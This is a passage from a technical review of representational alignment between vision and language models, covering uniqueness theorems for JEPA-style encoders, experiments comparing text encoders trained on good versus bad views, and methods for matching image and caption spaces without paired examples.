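Proposition 4 brings language models into the same framework. Write $h(c)$ for the representation of the text so far and $w_v$ for the vector of token $v$. The loss on the actual next token $y$ splits into two terms:

$$-\log p(y\mid c)=-\,h(c)^\top w_y+\log\sum_v\exp\big(h(c)^\top w_v\big).$$

The first term rewards a match between the text's embedding and the token's. The second penalises high scores for all tokens at once, which prevents collapse. In this sense, next-token prediction is a JEPA in which each positive pair is a text and its continuation.

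Despite the resemblance, Theorem 1 doesn't apply to language models, because they use separate encoders for the two members of the pair. The optimum is therefore unique up to an invertible linear map at best, as Roeder and colleagues showed.

A text and its continuation share an author and a style. By analogy with bad views, Balestriero and LeCun expect language models to devote dimensions to these nuisance features and to align less well with vision models. They call this a prediction, not a corollary, because Proposition 3 assumes a single encoder, and they test it in their training experiments.

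Features that are nuisance for alignment can still help predict text. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, built a small task with a scene $S$ and an observation detail $U$, each equal to 1 or −1, where a token's probability depended on $S+2U$. A whitened JEPA matched the scene almost perfectly, but a linear classifier trained on its slightly noisy outputs had a loss of 0.674 nats, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. With a next-token model's outputs, the loss was 0.387. When the token depended only on the scene, the JEPA did slightly better than the next-token model. A language model that discarded wording to resemble an image model would therefore get worse at predicting text.

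### Pairs that show the very same state

Balestriero and LeCun introduce good views as two observations of one scene. Li objected in November 2026 that Theorem 1 is vacuous under this description. If each observation determines the state, two observations of one scene have the same state, so $z'=z$. Every function on states then takes the same value on both members of a pair, so every eigenvalue is 1 and there is no spectral gap.

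In the four-state example, the table of pair probabilities becomes the identity matrix. With $k=1$, compare these two encoders:

| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Text encoder | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and both have zero loss because no pair joins two different states. They are uncorrelated, and their squared error after the best rotation is 2, the maximum for $k=1$. The pairs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 excluded the text encoder's solution because they linked dogs with wolves, and the new pairs contain no such links.

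This failure occurs for any $k$ below the number of states minus one, because every whitened function of the state is then a minimiser. If the number of states minus one is at least $2k$, two minimisers can be completely unrelated, with a squared error of $2k$ between them. Li calculates that with 60 states and $k = 8$, the set of optimal encoders has 436 dimensions, and rotating a single encoder accounts for only 28 of them.

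The objection also affects the quantitative results. Theorems 2 and 4 no longer help, because they need a spectral gap. Theorem 3 doesn't need one, so it still holds, but it can't show that two encoders agree. In the example just given, both encoders depend only on the state, so $\rho=1$ and the lower bound on the error is 0, even though the actual error is as large as possible.

### Does the general definition escape the objection?

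The formal statement in the appendix of Balestriero and LeCun's paper allows any symmetric distribution $\pi$, including one that pairs dogs with wolves. Li accepts this and doesn't dispute the proof. Under this general definition, Theorem 1 is a true conditional statement, and some cases meet its conditions, such as the four-state world at $k=1$.

The general definition does not specify where a suitable $\pi$ would come from. In the caption experiments, a positive pair consists of texts about one image. In the paper's illustration of good views, pairs join every description of a scene and never join descriptions of different scenes, which is the case without a gap. To get a gap, a developer would need pairs that link different but related states equally often in images and text. Video might provide such pairs if each moment counts as a state and the pairs join nearby moments, but the captions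 would then also have to describe single moments.

Unlike the idealised captions, real ones leave things out, and this can restore a gap. Suppose a caption writer uses the right word with probability 0.8 and confuses dog with wolf, or car with truck, with probability 0.2. Two independent captions of one state then use the same word with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$ and the two different words of one cluster with probability 0.32. A text encoder receives only the words. Across such pairs, the contrast between animals and vehicles has a correlation of 1, while the finer contrasts have a correlation of $0.68-0.32=0.36$, so the optimum at $k=1$ is unique again. Li proves the general result, in which the eigenvalues measure how much two independent observations of a state have in common.

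However, the same ambiguity undermines the claim that images and text share an optimum. The text encoder's solution now depends on which states are hard to tell apart from captions, and the image encoder's on which are hard to tell apart from photographs. If dogs and cars are hard to tell apart in small crops because both appear on streets, the image encoder's leading feature will be the place. Ambiguity makes each optimum unique, but it doesn't make the two equal unless photographs and captions obscure the same distinctions.

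Balestriero and LeCun list as a limitation that "no experiment meets the hypotheses of Theorem 1 exactly". Their models use a Gaussian penalty where the proof uses whitening, and most of their image encoders learn from crops. They add that real modalities lose information and that training on limited data relies on the network's own biases. Those biases would have to play an even larger role in the same-state case, where the objective has a vast number of perfect solutions. Li acknowledges that the experiments can still show that one way of making pairs produces better alignment than another.

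### Replacing whitening with a Gaussian penalty

The encoders in those experiments use LeJEPA, whose Gaussian penalty compares the embeddings with a bell curve along random directions. A finite world has finitely many embeddings, so they can't match a Gaussian exactly, and Proposition 1 doesn't extend to this case. Balestriero and LeCun assume without proof that the optimum is unique in this case.

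Uniqueness holds in some continuous worlds. Klindt and colleagues proved it for Gaussian hidden variables. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the result to other distributions under two conditions. The embeddings must follow the same distribution as the hidden variables, and the functions with the highest correlation across pairs below the constant function's must be exactly the linear combinations of the hidden coordinates. The optimal encoders are then exactly the rotations and reflections that map the hidden space onto itself.

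Even in a Gaussian world, the strength of the penalty matters. When Klindt and colleagues varied its weight, a weight of 0.5 made the encoder produce Gaussian outputs that carried no information about the hidden variables, and weights below 0.0001 were too small to identify those variables. Recovery was best, with $R^2$ above 0.96, at weights between 0.001 and 0.01 and pair correlations between 0.8 and 0.95.

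Xu proved that uniqueness can fail in finite worlds under a Gaussian penalty, even where whitening would guarantee it. In one counterexample, two scenes, A and B, can each be bright or dark. Positive pairs show the same scene 75% of the time and have independent brightness, so they are good views. The scene has an eigenvalue of 0.5 and everything else has 0. With whitening and $k=1$, the encoder would record the scene and ignore brightness.

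An encoder that ignores brightness produces only two values, and two points are a poor imitation of a bell curve. Four points can do better:

| | A, bright | A, dark | B, bright | B, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| After swapping the values for A | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

The first encoder has a total loss below 0.369. Every encoder that ignores brightness has a loss above 0.417, so each optimum must give different values to the bright and dark versions of at least one scene. Swapping those two values, as in the last row, changes neither part of the loss, because the set of outputs stays the same and the positive pairs don't distinguish bright from dark. The new encoder is not the negative of the old one, so the optimum isn't unique up to rotation. In this table, the correlation between the two encoders is only 0.58.

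The exact tie depends on the symmetry between bright and dark. Xu shows that after a tiny change in the pair probabilities, the swapped encoder's loss is still within 0.00003 of the minimum, but the encoder may no longer be optimal. Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so a near tie has much the same effect.

The other counterexample keeps exact whitening and adds a Gaussian penalty with a weight of 0.02. The world has 513 scenes, and the encoder has 512 dimensions. Two of the scenes make up half of all observations. Each observation also contains 512 random signs, which are independent for the two members of a pair. The table compares the best encoder that ignores these signs with one that reports only the signs:

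| Encoder | Prediction loss | Gaussian penalty, before weighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0 | 108.8 | 2.18 |
| Random signs only | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.27 |

The encoder that contains no information about the scene has the lower loss because the random signs produce a nearly Gaussian distribution along most directions. Whitening puts the two common scenes close to the origin and the rare ones far away, which is very unlike a Gaussian.

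Xu proves that every optimum in this world retains some nuisance and that two such encoders can't match exactly. The guaranteed effects are very small. Nuisance accounts for at least 0.015% of the variance, and the error between the encoders is above 0.0003 per dimension, compared with 2 for unrelated encoders. The real optimum may contain much more nuisance, but the proof doesn't determine how much. The world is also artificial, since two scenes rarely make up half of a dataset. Both counterexamples therefore show that the Gaussian version doesn't always have a unique optimum, but not how large the effect is for photographs and captions. They address the first version of Balestriero and LeCun's paper, which already presented this uniqueness as an assumption.

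### A guarantee that depends on the loss

A different route avoids the search for a unique optimum. Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, study InfoNCE, the contrastive loss that methods such as SimCLR use. Each modality has its own nuisance, which the positive pairs redraw independently. The pairs may also change the shared content, following a rule $J$ that is the same in both modalities. If $L_X$ and $L_Y$ are the two encoders' losses, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

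$$\text{CKA}\ge\cos\big(\theta(L_X)+\theta(L_Y)\big).$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, computed here with a Gaussian kernel, which gives most weight to nearby items. A low loss means that an encoder's table lies within a small angle $\theta$ of the table that $J$ defines, so the tables of two such encoders lie within $2\theta$ of each other. Their CKA is therefore at least 0.94 if $\theta$ is 10 degrees, and at least 0.5 if $\theta$ is 30 degrees.

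Unlike Theorem 1, this result applies to encoders that stop short of the optimum. It also has a converse, which is that if small changes in the input cause only limited changes in the embedding, a high loss in either modality puts an upper bound on the CKA.

The guarantee approaches 1 only as both losses approach 0. A loss of exactly zero would require paired inputs to have identical representations and all unrelated inputs to have perpendicular ones, which is impossible in a finite-dimensional space. The strength of the guarantee at the losses of real models depends on the theorem's constants, including how much of the shared content the pairs preserve.

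Mashiah and colleagues require a low loss instead of uniqueness, but they still require images and text to have positive pairs of the same kind. DINOv2's crops don't resample the nuisance independently, and next-token training doesn't minimise InfoNCE.

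## Do matching training pairs make models agree more?

The theorem about JEPAs doesn't cover DINOv2 and a language model, but the theory behind it predicts which kinds of training should produce more agreement. A text encoder should match vision models better if it learns from good views, meaning separate descriptions of one scene, than from parts of a single description. Balestriero and LeCun tested this by training text encoders in different ways on the same captions.

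### Three ways to learn from the same captions

The captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. Training used about 29,000 of the photographs. Every text encoder had 12 layers and 33 million parameters and started from random weights. One learned to give similar vectors to different captions of the same photograph, and another to give similar vectors to different spans of the same caption. Training for both cut the captions to random spans and masked 15% of the remaining tokens. A third encoder learned to predict the next token.

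A separate image encoder learned from crops of the same photographs. No encoder processed the other modality during training. Balestriero and LeCun then compared the encoders on 1,000 new photographs with one caption each. They also fitted a rotation on about 1,000 other pairs and counted how often the correct caption was the closest to its photograph. The scores are averages over three training runs:

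| Training of the text encoder | Neighbour score with the new image encoder | Correct caption ranked first | Neighbour score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different captions of one photograph | 0.062 | 4.4% | 0.232 |
| Spans of one caption | 0.047 | 2.7% | 0.132 |
| Next token | 0.042 | 2.1% | 0.122 |
| Next token, on two captions of one photograph in a row | 0.043 | 2.3% | 0.132 |
| Chance | 0.010 | 0.1% | 0.010 |

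The first encoder had an advantage besides its objective, because its training showed which captions belong to the same photograph. To control for this, the next-token model in the fourth row was given the same information. This hardly changed its agreement with the new image encoder. It helped a little more with DINOv2, but the score stayed far below 0.232.

The comparison with next-token prediction isn't entirely even. That model was trained on one caption per photograph per pass through the data, while the other two were trained on eight views at a time. It also began to overfit after 29 of the 200 passes, although stopping it there only raised its score with DINOv2 to 0.124. Balestriero and LeCun tuned the training settings only for the encoder with good views. The first two rows are the most controlled comparison because those encoders had the same loss and differed only in their positive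 pairs.

Pairing captions of the same photograph helped less when the encoder learned from whole captions instead of random spans. The share of photographs whose DINOv2 vector was closest to the correct caption fell from 24.6% to 18.5%. Two whole captions have more in common than two short spans, and some of what they share may be nuisance information.

### How much of an embedding depends on the scene

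The theory attributes the difference to nuisance, which for a caption is its particular wording. Five captions per photograph make it possible to estimate how much wording matters, because whatever varies among them can't come from the scene. Balestriero and LeCun did this for 2,014 photographs outside the training set, using the 32 leading directions of each text encoder after whitening. The scene-explained fraction is 1 if an embedding depends only on the scene, and it sets a minimum for the error that remains after the best rotation onto DINOv2:

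| Training of the text encoder | Scene-explained fraction | Minimum error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different captions | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| Spans of one caption | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Next token | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

Two unrelated encoders would have an error of 64. The encoders' errors rank as predicted, but even the best encoder's error is almost three times the minimum, so the bound leaves most of the mismatch unexplained. Moving from next-token prediction to good views lowered the minimum by 12.5 but the actual error by only 6.8. The rest of the error could come from visual details that DINOv2 encodes and captions omit, or from differences in how the encoders arrange the scenes themselves.

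The high fraction in the first row is expected, because that encoder was trained to give captions of the same photograph similar vectors. The fraction's correlation with agreement with vision is more informative. Across nine text encoders trained on various web texts, the rank correlation between this fraction and the neighbour score with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia images was 0.98.

Agreement was also concentrated in a few directions. After the best rotation, the correlation between the new image encoder and the good-view text encoder was 0.70 along the text encoder's leading direction and fell to about 0.1 by the 60th. This resembles the pattern that Koepke and colleagues found in large published models. A spectral gap would produce this pattern by protecting the leading directions, but Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that noise in low-variance directions would too.

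### Changing the pairs on both sides

In the Flickr experiment, the image encoder always learned from crops, which are bad views. Video makes good views possible for images too, since the frames of a clip are separate observations of roughly one scene. Balestriero and LeCun used about 7,000 clips with 20 captions each. The image encoder learned either from different frames of a clip or from crops of one frame, and the text encoder either from different captions or from spans of one. The neighbour scores on 1,000 new clips were:

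| | Text: different captions | Text: spans of one caption |
|---|---|---|
| Images: different frames | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| Images: crops of one frame | 0.059 | 0.039 |

The order was the same in all three training runs. Changing the text pairs raised the score by 0.020 to 0.024, but changing the image pairs raised it by only 0.004 to 0.008. The image effect also depends on the measure. When Balestriero and LeCun counted how often the correct caption was among the five closest, the encoder trained on crops did slightly better with the good-view text encoder (10.5% against 9.9%).

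The image encoder trained on crops agreed more with DINOv2, which also learned from crops, than the encoder trained on frames did (0.144 versus 0.132). Since crops are bad views, this supports the idea that similar training pairs matter, and not only that good views make better encoders.

Imperfect training pairs can still help a vision model agree with language. Mashiah and colleagues kept the text encoder fixed and trained vision encoders with different objectives. The vision encoder that learned from altered copies of each photograph, such as crops and mirror images, agreed most with both BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, and SBERT, a sentence encoder. A vision model therefore doesn't need separate photographs of each scene to gain some agreement with language. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) likewise found that the agreement of vision transformers with language depends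 strongly on their training objective.

### Training on web images' texts

The largest experiment used texts about 940 million web images. Each image came with its alt-text, the short description in a web page's code, and two captions that an AI captioning model had written. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters to give the texts of one image similar vectors. They compared it with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia images, following Huh and colleagues' procedure:

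| Text encoder | Neighbour score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| Different texts about one image, 109 million parameters | 0.184 |
| Next token, same texts and size | 0.111 |
| Two masked copies of one text, same texts and size | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.154 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |

The small encoder also scored higher than these language models on CKA and on 5,000 other captioned photographs. At least 43 of the Wikipedia captions appeared among its training texts, but removing them changed scores by at most 0.002 for the models that Balestriero and LeCun checked.

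The advantage over Qwen2.5 is only about 0.3 neighbours out of ten. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports a score of about 0.5 for models of the same modality, so most of the gap to that score remains even with good views. The language models also learned from general text for many purposes, while the small encoder learned only from texts about images. The comparison with the next-token model trained on the same texts is therefore better evidence about the effect of the objective.

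The score of 0.184 is the average of three runs. A fourth run, with twice the effective weight on the Gaussian penalty, scored 0.121, lower than Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and even the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did. After seeing this result, Balestriero and LeCun used the original weight in their other runs of this size, so they chose the setting partly by its score on the test. The average of all four runs is 0.168, which is still higher than the score of any language model they tried.

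In the weaker run, changing the penalty's weight lowered agreement by 0.063, nearly as much as the 0.073 difference between good views and next-token prediction. The uniqueness proof uses strict whitening, which has no such weight, and Xu proved that a Gaussian penalty can change what the optimal encoder represents. So agreement depends on more than the positive pairs. However, the weaker run matched Flickr photographs to captions as well as the other runs did, so the drop may be specific to the Wikipedia test.

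Agreement also depended on how many of the training pairs were good views. With a 33-million-parameter encoder, Balestriero and LeCun increased the number of images whose texts they used from 0.4 million to 51 million without lengthening the training. The neighbour score rose from 0.090 to 0.115 when all the views were good, but stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 when all were bad. Mixtures scored in between, though the score improved only once about 30% of the training items had good views.

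### The 42-fold comparison

Balestriero and LeCun conclude that good views need 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction. The 109-million-parameter encoder scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples with good views, and the next-token model scored 0.111 after 900 million:

$$\frac{900}{21.6}\approx42.$$

A sample with good views contains three texts, though, and a next-token sample contains one. Counted in tokens, the ratio is 14.

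Li doubts this comparison because it relies on a single checkpoint, mixes repeated with new data and defines samples differently for the two methods. The single checkpoint is the most serious problem, because Balestriero and LeCun didn't score the next-token model earlier in its training. If that model had already reached 0.109 after 300 million samples, the ratio would have been 14 in samples and about 5 in tokens. The good-view encoder also processed the texts of 2.16 million images about ten times each, while the next-token model could draw on the texts of 940 million images. The two runs used different learning rates and batch sizes as well.

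Comparing the two methods at equal training length avoids the question of when the next-token model reached its score. After 21.6 million samples from the same texts, the 33-million-parameter encoder scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-token prediction. Good views were clearly more efficient in this setting, but how much more is uncertain.

### Where the matching texts come from

Making good views requires knowing which texts describe the same scene. Suppose people looking at the same photograph write the captions "a woman on a ladder" and "someone repairing a roof". Nothing in the words shows that the captions belong together. An encoder that learns to place them near each other learns something about what appears together in photographs, even though it never processes one, because the grouping of the texts contains information from the images.

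The web texts contain more information from matched image-caption pairs because a captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each image. That model processes pictures with CLIP's image encoder, which learned from matched images and captions. To test how much this matters, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the captioner with a language model that paraphrased the alt-text without access to the image. The score on the same 2.24 million images fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

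Their other comparisons, all with the 33-million-parameter encoder, show that the benefit of good views depends on the texts:

| Texts | Neighbour score, good views | Neighbour score, bad views | Correct caption first, good views | Correct caption first, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two AI captions, 50 million images | 0.125 | 0.063 | 37.6% | 29.0% |
| Two AI captions, 50 million images | 0.096 | 0.092 | 38.6% | 32.5% |
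| Alt-text and its paraphrase, 2.24 million images | 0.060 | 0.055 | 23.3% | 18.0% |

In the last row, the encoder with bad views used only the alt-text. The percentages are for Flickr photographs and DINOv2, where good views helped with all three kinds of text. But on the Wikipedia images, good views made a large difference only when they could pair an alt-text with an AI caption.

The theory offers an explanation for this. Two captions from one captioner probably share a style, and a paraphrase keeps many of the original alt-text's peculiarities. An alt-text and an AI caption have different origins, so they are more likely to agree only about the scene. But this is also the pairing that connects a web author's words with CLIP's analysis of the picture, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of independent wording from that of the visual information.

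Balestriero and LeCun accept that their comparison with large language models relies on the captioner, but argue that comparisons between kinds of pairs on identical texts do not. They are right about the direction of the effect, though its size on the Wikipedia test ranged from 0.004 to 0.062 depending on which texts both encoders used.

### Objectives and similarity among vision models

A broader comparison of published models also suggests that objectives matter. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, which ranged from everyday photographs to satellite and medical images. They then tested whether the pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. For example, if SimCLR resembles DINOv2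 more than it resembles a supervised classifier on pictures of flowers, the same may not be true on pictures of aircraft.

The average correlation between two datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The consistency of the similarities depended mainly on the models' training objective. The 20 self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities, both among themselves and with other models. Similarities between the 14 models trained on images with text and the 30 supervised classifiers were the least consistent. Architecture and size mattered less. Ciernik and colleagues confirmed the pattern with six reference models that combined two architectures with the three kinds of objective.

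In this collection, models with different objectives also tend to have different training data. For instance, only models trained with text used the largest datasets, and all the models trained on the larger version of ImageNet were classifiers. Ciernik and colleagues therefore also compared four classifier architectures trained on either ImageNet or a dataset of scenes. The models trained on scenes had more consistent similarities, so the training data also affect consistency.

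These results count against the idea that strong models come to represent images alike whatever their objective. On ImageNet, many pairs of models performed well despite low similarity. But similarity can be consistent and still low, since two models could be equally unlike each other on every dataset. The models trained with text were the most similar to one another, although their similarities were less consistent than those of the self-supervised models. The study included no language models, so it can't show whether matching objectives makes vision and language models represent things more alike.

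### Why the experiments don't test the theorem

With the network and texts held fixed, the choice of positive pairs changed how well a text encoder matched vision models, usually in the direction the theory predicts. This doesn't seem to be only because some pairs produce better text encoders in general. On tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing, all-mpnet-base-v2, a sentence encoder trained on a billion sentence pairs, had a correlation of 0.83 with human judgements, compared with 0.63 for the 33-million-parameter encoder trained with good views on the texts of 50 million images. But their neighbour scores with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia images were similar, at 0.118 and 0.125 respectively.

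The theorem predicts something much stronger, a perfect match up to a rotation. The experiments don't meet its conditions, so no score, including the observed 0.184, could confirm or refute it.

The idealised theorem can't explain why these good views helped either, because the views pair descriptions of the same scene, and Li showed that the theorem's optimum is far from unique in that case. Li therefore treats the results as evidence about the quality of pairs, "not a test of the theorem".

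A closer test would separate the effect of matching pairs from the effect of better pairs, meaning those with less nuisance. DINOv2's closer agreement with the encoder trained on crops partly does this, but both are image models. In the image-text comparisons, the encoders whose pairs matched better also had pairs with less nuisance, so either difference could have raised the scores.

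## Can the two spaces be matched without paired examples?

Every measure of agreement so far relies on knowing which caption belongs to which image. A harder test is to find the rotation that aligns a set of image vectors with a set of caption vectors when none of the captions describes any of the images. If the two spaces differ only by a rotation, the shapes of the two sets of points might be enough to find it.

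### What means, covariances and pairs reveal

The mean and covariance, the simplest description of a cloud's shape, can't determine how to match whitened embeddings because a rotation leaves both unchanged. Every rotation fits equally well, so Balestriero and LeCun conclude that a method without pairs has to use finer structure.

Matching the two spaces is easy with paired examples. If the spaces match exactly and have $k$ dimensions, $k$ pairs whose vectors span the space determine the rotation. Li calculates that $r < k$ independent pairs leave $(k-r)(k-r-1)/2$ parameters free. In 768 dimensions, 100 pairs leave about 223,000 of the 295,000 parameters undetermined, while 767 pairs leave only the choice of whether to reflect one direction. If the match is noisy, halving the error takes four times as many pairs.

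### Why symmetry makes a match ambiguous

The image encoder in the first toy example placed dog, wolf, car and truck at the corners of a rectangle. Whitening turns the rectangle into a square with corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose a text encoder produces the same square, but we don't know which corner belongs to which word.

Each corner of the square has two others at distance 2 and one at distance 2.8, and a quarter turn or a reflection changes none of these distances. Of the 24 ways to match four images with four words, eight reproduce every distance, and only one of the eight is right. Picking one of the eight at random gets one item in four right on average, no better than picking from all 24. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) proves more generally that if a relabelling leaves the table of distances unchanged, no sample size or search algorithm can rule it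 out.

An irregular arrangement removes the ambiguity. If the dog moves to (2, 2), the only wrong matching that still fits swaps wolf and car. If the wolf then moves to (1, −2), all six distances differ and only the correct matching fits.

### When the match is unique

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, extend this reasoning to whole data distributions. They treat the data as a smooth surface and each model as a coordinate system on it, much as two maps of the Earth can use different projections. If $f_a$ and $f_b$ take each model's coordinates back to the data, the map from one model to the other is

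$$A=f_b^{-1}\circ f_a.$$

Recovering $A$ from distances and distributions alone requires two things:

1. Both models must assign the same distance to any given pair of data points.
2. The data must have no symmetry. If some transformation $S$ of the surface preserves all distances and the distribution of the data, then $f_b^{-1}\circ S\circ f_a$ fits the unpaired data exactly as well as $A$ does.

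Data spread evenly over a sphere violate the second condition because every rotation leaves the distribution unchanged. A single cluster on the sphere allows rotations about its axis. Three clusters of different sizes in general positions allow none, so the match is unique. Syrota and colleagues prove that symmetric distributions are exceptional, because an arbitrarily small change can break a symmetry, while a small enough change to an asymmetric distribution cannot create one.

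Near-symmetries in the data can still make the matching fail. When Syrota and colleagues matched image models trained on photographs of faces, the method succeeded in 28 of 35 runs. In the other seven, it matched most faces to their mirror images, because flipping a set of face photographs hardly changes its distribution.

Matching also depends on whether both sets contain the same items. If one set is a shuffled copy of the other, even points drawn uniformly from a sphere can be matched exactly, because the distances between points in a random sample almost surely all differ. If the sets contain different items, these chance differences in distance don't correspond across the sets, so only irregularities in the underlying distribution help.

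The first condition is hard to meet with ordinary distances between embeddings. Syrota and colleagues compared image models on pictures of clothing, using models with different prior distributions over their hidden variables. Even a rotation fitted on the true pairs found the right picture for only 7% of test items. Their method, which measures distances in pixel space, reached 87% without any pairs. Pixel distances have no counterpart for sentences, so photographs and captions lack this common measure. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an image model and a language model, and matching them depends on whether their embedding distances happen to agree.

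Some training objectives also remove the irregularities that matching relies on. Many contrastive losses spread embeddings evenly over a sphere, and LeJEPA pushes them towards an isotropic Gaussian. Rotating either distribution leaves it unchanged. In the Gaussian setting of Klindt and colleagues, two models at their shared optimum would agree perfectly up to a rotation, but that rotation could not be identified from any amount of unpaired data.

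### Fixing the rotation and the order of the variables

Matching two spaces to each other is a smaller task than finding the hidden variables in either of them. Even when pairs have fixed the rotation between two models, we can rotate both spaces together without disturbing the match. And if we knew the directions of the hidden variables, we might still not know which one is size and which is colour. Li lists what extra information would settle each question:

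| Extra information | Fixes the rotation? | Fixes the order of the variables? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough paired examples | Only between the two spaces | No |
| Known noise, the same for every state | No | No |
| Known noise that varies with the state | In some cases | No |
| Labels for corresponding variables | No | Yes, but not their signs |
| Known values of some variables | No | For those variables, once their directions are known |
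| Variables with differently shaped distributions | Yes, except for order and signs | Between the two spaces, except for signs |

The last kind of information could replace pairs. Independent component analysis finds the directions of the variables in each space, and we can then match a skewed variable in one space with the equally skewed variable in the other. In Li's simulations, this recovered the correct order every time when the variables' distributions had different shapes, and did no better than chance when the shapes were the same. The square's two coordinates have the same distribution, so two orders and four choices of sign give the eight matchings. Li's result also assumes that the variables are independent and non-Gaussian, which is hard to verify for real embeddings.

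### Translating between text encoders

Researchers first matched spaces without paired examples for word vectors in different languages. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for encoders of whole texts. Its method, vec2vec, trains one network to translate an encoder's vectors into another encoder's space, and trains other networks to distinguish the translations from genuine vectors. Translations could look genuine but be assigned to the wrong texts, so the training also penalizes vectors that change when translated there and back, and changes in the inner products between texts' vectors.

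Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two separate sets of a million passages and tested it on new ones. The correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translation in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. Six of the 20 pairings were easy because the untranslated vectors already matched almost perfectly, which may be because all six involve encoders built on BERT. Accuracy on the other 14 also ranged from 82% to 100%, so the method works beyond these easy cases.

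The translations were less reliable on other kinds of text, with accuracy on medical records ranging from 1% to 100%. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. They conjecture that such translation is possible between networks with the same objective and modality, which does not cover matching photographs to captions.

### Matching classes of images with their names

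Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, crossed the modalities on a small scale. They averaged the image vectors of each class and the text vectors of several prompts for its name. With $X_{ij}$ as the distance between two classes in the image space and $Y_{ij}$ as the distance in the text space, they looked for the matching $\pi$ that minimises

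$$\sum_{i,j}\big(X_{ij}-Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)^2.$$

Ten classes allow about 3.6 million matchings, few enough to check them all. With DINOv2, the best matching assigned up to 80% of the names correctly on CIFAR-10 and all of them on another dataset with the same ten classes, where chance would give 10%. The search has to be nearly perfect. In one comparison, the true minimum was 100% accurate, while the matching from a standard approximate solver was 38% accurate.

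The averages in this experiment depend on labels that group the images by class. When Schnaus and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 images by automatic clustering instead, the best combination of models classified 51.1% of them correctly. They also matched larger sets of classes, often accurately for up to about 40, but they had used the true pairing to select classes that the two models arrange similarly. These results show that some sets of that size can be matched, but not that an arbitrary set of 40 classes can be.

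### Matching individual photographs with captions

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, removed the labels and matched individual items. Their method, GeoWarP, searches for a rotation $W$ and a matching $T$ at the same time:

$$\min_{W,\,T}\;\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\|Wx_i-y_j\|^2.$$

If we knew either one, finding the other would be easy. Starting from a random guess leads nowhere, so GeoWarP begins with a coarse match and refines it:

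1. Draw 10,000 images and 10,000 captions at random, and group each set into 30 clusters.
2. Compare the two sets of cluster centres, and choose the pairing with the highest CKA.
3. Repeat both steps 30 times, and average the results into one rough map between the spaces.
4. Use this map to assign each image a provisional caption, and fit a rotation to these provisional pairs.
5. Draw new batches, match them using the current rotation, and refit the rotation. Repeat this 100 times.

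The provisional pairs are never true pairs, because each caption belongs to a different image. A photograph of a surfer can at best be matched with a caption about another surfer.

Schnaus and colleagues tested 21 combinations of vision and language models on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They measured the share of wrong captions that rank above the correct one, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 by chance. The average was 0.154, which means that about 6,200 of the roughly 40,500 test captions ranked above the correct one. This is too imprecise to find the right caption, but enough to identify the general subject. An earlier method, mini-vec2vec, scored 0.223, while CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, reaches 0.0006. The rotation can also be used to classify images by comparing them with class names. The correct class came first for 47.4% of CIFAR-10 images. It was among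 the top five for 30.1% of images on CIFAR-100 and 26.5% on ImageNet-100, where guessing would give 5%.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, matched each of seven vision models with each of three text models, using five random seeds per pair. Of the 105 fits, 68 had an error above 0.05, their threshold for failure. They then combined the vision models into one space and the text models into another. The correspondences within each modality are known, because all the vision models can process the same images and all the text models the same captions. Matching the two pooled spaces removed every failure and cut the average error from 0.146 to 0.010. Average zero-shot accuracy on ten datasets rose from 10.9% to 19.6%, and the pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, higher than that of any single pair. Pooling probably averages out the peculiarities of individual models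 and leaves more of what vision and language models have in common.

### The effect of the text encoder

Balestriero and LeCun reran GeoWarP with the smallest DINOv2 model in its list and their own text encoders, including those they had trained on the texts of 940 million web images:

| Text encoder | Ranking error | CIFAR-10, first guess | CIFAR-100, top five | ImageNet-100, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
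| Different texts about one image, 109 million parameters | 0.018 | 86.0% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| Two masked copies of one text, same size | 0.026 | 78.1% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Next token, same size | 0.287 | 25.5% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 83.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 84.0% | 67.0% | 68.7% |

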